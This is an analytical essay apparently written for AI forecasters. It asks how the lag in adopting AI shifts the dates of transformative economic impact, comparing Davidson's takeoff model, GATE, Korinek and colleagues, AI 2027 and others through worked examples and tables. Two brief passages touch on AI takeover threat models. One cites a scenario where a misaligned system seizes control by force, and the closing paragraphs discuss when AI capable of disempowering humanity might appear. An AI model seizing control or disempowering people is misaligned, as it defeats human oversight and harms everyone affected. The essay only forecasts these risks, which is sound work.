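If AI labour causes most of the acceleration, progress depends mainly on how quickly an AI company uses its own models. If research compute causes much of it, progress also depends on money from customers or investors. Slow adoption by law firms, for example, could then hold back research even at a company whose engineers use every model immediately.

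Anthropic seems to use its models quickly. The AI Futures Project dates the internal deployment of Claude Mythos Preview to 24 February 2026, six weeks before the date it gives for the model itself, 7 April. It also cites surveys in which Anthropic employees' typical estimate of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to four times in about seven months. The first survey covered heavy users of Claude Code, and employees probably overestimate the effect. An earlier METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

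### Can research feedback become explosive?

In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the feedback from GDP to research hardly matters before 2030. The share of GDP spent on research follows a preset path, starting at 3.5% in 2024, so when AI raises GDP it also raises research spending. In the extreme scenario, both are 32% higher in 2030 than they would be without AI. By the paper's formula, a lasting 1% rise in research spending eventually increases the stock of ideas by about 0.35%, so a lasting 32% rise would increase it by about 10%. But this takes decades, and by 2030 the increase is only 0.6%.

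Korinek and colleagues contrast this with another 2026 paper, by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, in which research can drive explosive acceleration. They explain that their own model can't produce this result because it omits important feedback between research and automation. In it, new ideas make workers more productive at every task but don't make AI better at taking over tasks. They set AI's abilities in advance, and the values they choose already include any gains from AI improving itself. They therefore call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

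Under this assumption, slow adoption also has no effect on AI's abilities. If a user cuts diffusion in 2030 from 60% to 20%, GDP falls, but AI can still do the same tasks.

Davidson's 2023 report illustrates how the missing feedback could become explosive. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative software research has led to about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and their work leads to more than another doubling. Each round is larger than the last, so progress accelerates. If a doubling of research led to only 0.35 doublings of efficiency, each round would be smaller and the process would fade.

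The result depends on whether researchers can make progress without more computing power for experiments. With Greenblatt's exponent and a fixed amount of research compute, doubling the number of AI researchers raises the effective research input by only 46%. Davidson's 1.25 doublings then become about 0.69, and progress slows unless the company adds chips or finds ways to experiment with less compute. Combining numbers from two models is crude, but it shows how a moderate change in one assumption can turn accelerating progress into slowing progress. Davidson thinks software progress would more likely than not accelerate on its own after AGI, though he names compute-intensive experiments and training runs that last for months as possible obstacles.

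### Waiting for chips and customers

If AI research needs more computing power, the time it takes to build chips and data centres also delays capability. For each scale of investment, Epoch AI estimates the time from planning a project to using it.

| What the company needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
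| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power when Epoch AI made the estimate, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because companies can shift computing power to them from other uses.

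Adoption affects the pace of a thousandfold expansion because investors are unlikely to fund it all at once. Epoch AI expects them to fund one stage, see how well the resulting products sell, and then decide whether to fund the next. Each stage therefore lasts as long as construction plus the time needed to judge from sales whether the investment was worthwhile.

Suppose each stage multiplies computing power by ten and takes two years to build. If investors then need one year of sales to see that the investment is paying off, computing power grows tenfold every three years, or about 2.2-fold a year. If firms adopt AI so slowly that investors need three years of sales, each stage takes five years and growth falls to about 1.6-fold a year. Slow adoption in the wider economy would then delay stronger AI, even if no AI company were slow to use its own models.

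Investors may not wait this long. They could treat test results as a sign of future revenue, or start one project before the last has paid off. Builders can also work faster than usual. xAI, for example, finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Broadcom's chip shipments have jumped recently, with no sign of a slowdown so far.

GATE makes rapid expansion expensive, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the model doesn't explicitly include construction steps that must happen in sequence. The AI Futures Model takes its computing trends as given. Someone who expects weak sales to slow data centre construction can enter a lower trend, but has to work out separately how much lower it should be.

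## How far do the dates for transformative impact move when the lag changes?

Suppose AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks at year 0 and all of them at year 3, with steady progress in between. Three years is about the median takeoff in Davidson's simulations. Suppose also that slow adoption does not slow AI research, so capabilities follow the same path however long firms take to adopt AI. The date when AI actually does the work then depends only on the lag.

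### Three lags on one path

If every task has a five-year lag, AI does 20% of tasks in year 5 and all of them in year 8. The lag delays every date by five years, but impact takeoff still takes three years.

The result is very different if firms adopt stronger AI faster. Suppose the lag falls steadily from eight years for the AI of year 0 to one year for the AI of year 3. On its own, the AI of year 0 would come into use in year 8, that of year 1 in year 6.7, and that of year 2 in year 5.3. The strongest AI, from year 3, comes into use first, in year 4. Since it can do everything the weaker ones can, the economy goes from almost no use of AI to full use in year 4.

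Both cases follow one rule:

impact takeoff = capability takeoff − fall in the lag

If the lag falls from five years to three, impact takeoff takes one year, from year 5 to year 6. If the lag falls by three years or more, impact takeoff takes no time, because better systems overtake the earlier ones before firms have adopted them. With a fall of more than three years, the lag for weak AI no longer affects the date of full use. Raising it from eight years to 20, for example, would still leave full use in year 4. Evidence about how slowly firms adopted the chatbots of 2023 would then be almost no help in predicting the impact date.

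Firms' planning could produce this pattern. A law firm that expects a far better system in three years has little reason to start an eight-year reorganisation around today's system. Waiting lengthens the lag for weak AI and makes the eventual change more sudden.

These two cases treat adoption as a single event at the end of the lag, but in practice it spreads out. Suppose instead that the use of AI for each task follows a logistic curve and reaches 10% of instances two years after AI becomes able to do the task, and 90% after ten years. The curve is

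d(t) = 1 / (1 + 3^(−(t − 6)/2))

where t is the number of years since AI became able to do the task. Use reaches 5% after about 0.6 years, 50% after six years and 90% after ten. All three figures describe the same technology and the same firms, so the lag is less than a year, six years or ten years depending on the threshold. The curve also gives 3.6% use on the first day, because a logistic curve never quite falls to zero. A modeller who wants a deployment lag as well has to shift the whole curve to the right.

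The effect of slower adoption depends on whether the adoption curve shifts or stretches. Shifting it by five years delays every threshold by five years. Stretching it so that adoption takes twice as long at every stage delays 5% use by 0.6 years, 50% use by six years and 90% use by ten years.

The table applies each lag to the whole path from 20% to 100%. The last column assumes that output rises only by the minimum amount, to 1/(1 − x) times its old level when AI does a share x of tasks. It leaves out ordinary growth and any use of AI before year 0.

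| Lag | Year AI does 20% of tasks | Year AI does 50% | Year AI does 90% | Year growth passes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Fixed at five years | 5 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 5 |
| Falling from eight years to one | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Adoption curve | 4.5 | 7.2 | 11.4 | 7.3 |

The fixed lag and the curve differ by only half a year at 20% of tasks, but by almost four years at 90%. Replacing the curve with a fixed lag at its midpoint, six years, would give nearly the right date for 50%, but the date for 20% would be a year and a half too late and the date for 90% almost three years too early.

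The adoption curve also reconciles Davidson's estimates in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* of three years for capability takeoff and ten for actual use, without the longer lag for the last tasks that they seemed to require. When every task has the same curve, use takes 8.3 years to go from 20% to 95%, and a slightly slower curve would give ten years.

### Does better AI shorten its own lag?

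Whether the fixed or the falling lag is more accurate depends on how much of the delay better AI could remove. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes an extreme version of the falling lag, in which regulation blocks almost all of AI's economic effects until a misaligned system takes control by force. It also describes the opposite case, in which AI's abilities improve quickly but people remove the obstacles to its use gradually over many decades.

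One argument for a shrinking lag is that much of the work of adopting AI makes up for what it can't learn by itself. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembles one. A developer could train a model to do this, but another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's job includes many similar small judgements that change from day to day. Building a training process for each would cost more than it saved. A new human colleague learns to make these judgements on the job, and an AI that could do the same would need no custom training.

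On this account, the lag falls when AI gets better at learning on the job, regardless of its test scores. That would explain why Patel saw models in late 2025 becoming more impressive quickly but more useful slowly. How suddenly the lag falls depends on how suddenly AI gains this ability. Patel expected a first version within a year and human-level learning five to ten years after that, with competitors soon copying each advance. If the lag fell from eight years to one over ten years of progress instead of three years, AI would come into use quickly, between year 8 and year 11, but not all at once. He now expects AI's abilities to arrive sooner, which makes a steeper fall in the lag more likely on his view.

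Patel also cites the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy at once, and that artificial general intelligence could do whatever they do to fit in. The comparison works well for a single vacancy but less well for a whole economy, because immigrants arrive in small numbers compared with the existing workforce and mostly take jobs that employers have already designed for people. Some, such as doctors, also have to wait for a licence. Millions of AI workers arriving in the same year would change what the jobs are and who manages whom, and firms have less experience with such changes than with hiring.

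Stronger AI might also be worth more effort to adopt. Patel notes that the best few percent of people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. An AI that matches the median worker is therefore worth less than you would expect from its abilities, while one that matches the best could have an explosive effect. A managing partner might put off a reorganisation that would cut the cost of routine contracts by a tenth, but rush it through if it would give every client the best negotiator in the country.

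A third way for the lag to shrink is for AI to remove obstacles outside the firm. Davidson expects better AI to bring the actual deployment lag down towards the necessary lag, which is at most a year under his definition of "readily". The one-year lag for the strongest AI in the worked case is therefore optimistic, because it assumes that regulators, professional bodies and hesitant customers add no further delay. Davidson thinks competition could limit delays in strategically important fields, so an army might approach the necessary lag long before a hospital does.

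Physical work is the main difficulty for this view, because a firm can copy an AI system in minutes but not a warehouse. Davidson's limit on how much unlimited AI could raise output without new equipment is sixfold, but a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report* gives only fourfold. The report adds that going from 100 billion AI workers to a trillion might fall far short of doubling output. Better AI does little to raise this limit until someone builds more equipment.

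Patel's partial answer is that robotics is mostly a software problem. People can learn to do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little training, so an AI that learned like a person could too. But even if existing hardware is good enough, there still have to be enough robots. In AI 2027, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, making 100 million would take more than eight years. If production doubled every year, as the scenario roughly expects, it would still take about three. Factory output therefore sets a minimum lag for physical work, however capable the AI is.

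Trust creates a different problem, because the strongest AI is also the newest. A hospital may want two years of results from its own wards before it relies on a diagnostic system. If developers replace the system every six months, no version lasts long enough to build that record. The lag would shrink if the hospital trusted a developer's whole series of models after a few good ones. If it instead restarted its trials with every version, faster progress in AI would lengthen the lag.

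Narayanan and Kapoor take an even stronger position, under which the lag would also slow capability progress. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises it, each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, and each deployment will take as long as it did for other technologies. If getting from 20% of tasks to all of them took three rounds, each with a year of development after a five-year wait, AI would reach 100% in year 18 instead of year 3. *Lab vs. Life* also gives the counterargument that developers may be able to improve some sophisticated skills, such as coding, in the laboratory alone, and that an AI that became extremely good at those might have general abilities that carried over to other work.

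The case for a shrinking lag is strongest for work that a firm could already give to a remote employee, and weakest for physical and licensed work. If half of all tasks have the falling lag and the other half have a fixed lag of 15 years, AI does half of all tasks in year 4, and output at least doubles. AI use then hardly rises until year 15, and becomes complete in year 18. Under these same assumptions, the date of transformative impact is year 4 if the term means a doubling of output, but year 15 or later if it means AI doing most of the economy's work.

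### Adding five years to each model

The models' output dates refer to different events, so five more years of lag can mean different things in different models. Entries marked "derived" are calculated from the models' published dates and equations. The other entries are published.

| Model | Where the lag enters | Default value | What the output date means | Effect of five more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
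| Full Takeoff Model | Nowhere, apart from the one-year limit in "readily" | Zero | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks (median 2043) | Full use in about 2048 (derived) |
| GATE | Nowhere | Zero | Growth if every new ability comes into use at once (23% in 2027) | 23% growth in 2032 at the earliest (derived) |
| Korinek and colleagues | A separate diffusion rate | 20%, 40% or 60% by 2030 | GDP at the start of 2030 | Gain in the substantial scenario falls from 8.3% to about 4% (derived) |
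| AI 2027 | The intervals between events | A few months to two years (derived) | The date of each event in the story | Most people's work no longer needed in late 2034 instead of late 2029 (derived) |
| AI Futures Model | Nowhere outside AI companies | None | AI reaches an ability such as TED-AI (about even odds by the end of 2027) | Forecast date unchanged; wide use around the end of 2032 (derived) |

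The derived dates for the Full Takeoff Model, AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model are each model's date for transformative impact plus five years, with the dates for AI's abilities unchanged. This calculation leaves out the feedback from adoption to AI research, which would make the derived dates somewhat later.

For GATE, 2032 is a minimum because delayed gains would also justify less investment in data centres, so AI's abilities would arrive later too.

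Adding five years of lag to the model by Korinek and colleagues moves the date when the substantial scenario reaches 40% diffusion from the start of 2030 to the start of 2035. The starting point stays fixed because diffusion had already reached 10% by mid-2026. A logistic curve through these two points gives 19% diffusion in 2030. This is almost the same as in the modest scenario, but the AI is better, so the gain in GDP is about 4% instead of 1.6%.

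The extrapolation of AI companies' revenue doesn't appear in the table because recent sales growth already reflects how slowly customers adopt AI. Adding five years to the projected date would count the lag twice.

Some studies vary the arrival date of transformative AI instead of the lag. *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh that finds starkly different outcomes across three scenarios: transformative AI emerges in five years, it emerges in 20 years, or automation continues gradually as in past decades. A reader could use the 20-year scenario to represent AI that exists in five years and takes another 15 to spread. The match would be imperfect because, with that lag, investors and workers would have 15 years to see the technology and prepare before it transformed the economy, and developers would have the same 15 years to improve it.

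### The lag compared with other inputs

To find out which inputs matter most in the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value and kept the others fixed. He ranks them by their effect on the length of takeoff:

1. The effective compute needed to train AGI
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. The loss of efficiency when more researchers work in parallel
4. How much software improves for a given increase in research
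5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. How much the remaining human tasks hold up research
7. How far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer

The model has no input for the lag, so the lag's absence from the list doesn't mean that it is unimportant. The ranking also concerns the length of capability takeoff, and an input that has little effect on that length could still change the impact date a lot.

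Davidson reran the simulations after lowering the median training requirement by five orders of magnitude, from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations. The median year of full capability moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. The 90th percentile for full capability moved much further, from 2100 or later to 2055.

Each additional order of magnitude in the training requirement therefore delays the median date by about two years. Davidson's single runs with best-guess inputs give the same rate. Training requirements of about 10³³, 10³⁶ and 10³⁹ operations lead to full automation in 2038, 2044 and 2050, though he also widens the effective FLOP gap as the requirement rises. At this rate, a five-year lag delays the impact date as much as a 300-fold increase in the training requirement. Estimates of the requirement differ by far more than that, so Davidson was right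 to treat it as the larger uncertainty in 2023.

A five-year lag matters about as much as several inputs he modelled in detail. In his best-guess run, full automation comes about five years earlier if AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. More optimistic assumptions about the pace of software progress bring AGI forward by two to five years. The model can vary both inputs, but it leaves out the lag, which could cancel the effect of either on the impact date.

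Medians also don't show how much the lag matters for early dates. Even when the median was decades away, a five-year lag removed about half of the probability of full use by 2035. Interpolating between the published percentiles of the original simulations gives about a 26% chance that AI could do all cognitive tasks before 2035. With a fixed five-year lag, AI would have to reach that ability before 2030 to be in full use by 2035, which has about an 11% chance. With the lower training requirement, the lag cuts the chance from 54% to 28%.

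Potlogea and Ho found that making the bottlenecks between tasks in GATE much tighter typically did not prevent a massive acceleration in growth in the first five years of the simulation. A five-year lag would prevent it by definition, because nothing that AI learned to do in those years would be in use yet. The lag may therefore reduce near-term growth more than the other changes critics have suggested for GATE, though it would have less effect on how high growth eventually goes.

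### From a fifth of the wait to most of it

A lag of five to ten years may seem minor when capability is decades away but decisive when it is close. To test this, the table adds each lag to a forecast capability date and shows the lag as a share of the total wait, measured from when the forecast was made. All the shares are calculated from the forecast dates and lags.

| Capability forecast | Years until capability | Share due to a five-year lag | Share due to a ten-year lag |
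|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors, as Davidson adjusted it in 2023 (2053) | 30 | 14% | 25% |
| Full Takeoff Model, 2023 (2043) | 20 | 20% | 33% |
| Full Takeoff Model with lower training requirements, 2023 (2034) | 10 | 33% | 50% |
| GATE with median parameters, 2025 (2034) | 9 | 36% | 53% |
| TED-AI, AI Futures Project, November 2026 (end of 2027) | 1 | 83% | 91% |

The lag makes up more than half of the wait for transformative impact whenever it is longer than the time until capability, which for the newest forecasts means any lag above about a year. In 2023, a five-year lag was a fairly small part of the wait, but a ten-year lag was already a third of it, even with Davidson's median of 2043. The claim that the lag mattered little in 2023 is therefore less convincing.

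The lag also accounts for a larger share of the uncertainty in the impact date as capability dates get closer. Suppose a forecaster's capability date has a standard deviation of ten years, and the lag, which is independent of it, has a standard deviation of five years. The lag accounts for a fifth of the variance in the impact date. If the standard deviation of the capability date shrinks to two years, the lag accounts for 86% of the variance. Further work on training requirements or research productivity would then improve the forecast of economic impact very little.

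Economists seem to disagree with AI forecasters mainly over what happens after AI becomes capable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists expect AI's abilities to improve significantly by 2030 but don't expect dramatically different economic outcomes. When they explained their GDP forecasts, some wrote that AI would spread unevenly and with a delay. They didn't say how long the delay would be, so their explanations can't be compared directly with a lag of five or ten years.

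Current statistics also can't show whether AI's effects on the labour market will stay small or an extreme scenario has only just begun. Korinek and colleagues note that these effects have been muted so far, although AI use has grown rapidly, which is consistent with both possibilities. A long lag would make the two hard to distinguish for longer.

The arithmetic in the table depends on the capability dates being right. In August 2026, Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, even assuming that AI progressed as fast as technically feasible. The project has since shortened its forecasts a lot, but his August figures implied a 20% chance that even this earlier milestone was more than eight years away. If capability takes another 20 years, a five-year lag is again only a fifth of the total wait.

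It also depends on the lag staying at five or ten years, and some of the reasons for expecting AI soon are also reasons for expecting a shorter lag. Forecasters who date TED-AI to 2027 generally expect AI to keep improving quickly afterwards, and Davidson expects superintelligence less than a year after AGI. If TED-AI arrived at the end of 2027 with a ten-year lag, it would come into wide use at the end of 2037. But if superintelligence followed a year later with a one-year lag, it would be in wide use by the end of 2029, and the ten-year lag would never apply. Wide use would then come eight years earlier, though the two capability dates are only a year apart.

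Part of the lag may also have passed already. Many firms have bought AI tools, given them access to documents and written rules for their use, and they won't have to repeat all of this for a stronger system. A five-year lag that began in 2025 has four years left at the end of 2026. This earlier work shortens the remaining lag most where the new AI fits into the same tools and rules. A law firm that uses a chatbot for drafting has done little of the preparation it would need to let AI approve contracts.

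*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* objects more broadly that adding some years for diffusion only delays the same outcome, and that even ten years isn't long. The outcome is the same if nothing else changes in the meantime, but anyone planning a career, a pension or a power station needs to know whether the economy will change in 2029 or in 2037. A lag also delays some effects more than others, because AI can become dangerous before firms have adopted it.

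In January 2023, Davidson estimated a chance of about 15% that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when the first AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared. He equated $3 trillion a year with automating about 6% of cognitive tasks. He expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of all cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. On the three-year path with the adoption curve, AI is doing 6% of tasks after about 2.2 years, when it can already do 79%. It can do 85% about three months later.

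He went no higher than 15% partly because he thought AGI was unlikely by 2030, so firms would have several years to put weaker systems to use. A forecaster who expects TED-AI in 2027 and keeps the long lag gives firms much less time to do this, and should put the chance higher unless AI's present use is already close to $3 trillion a year.
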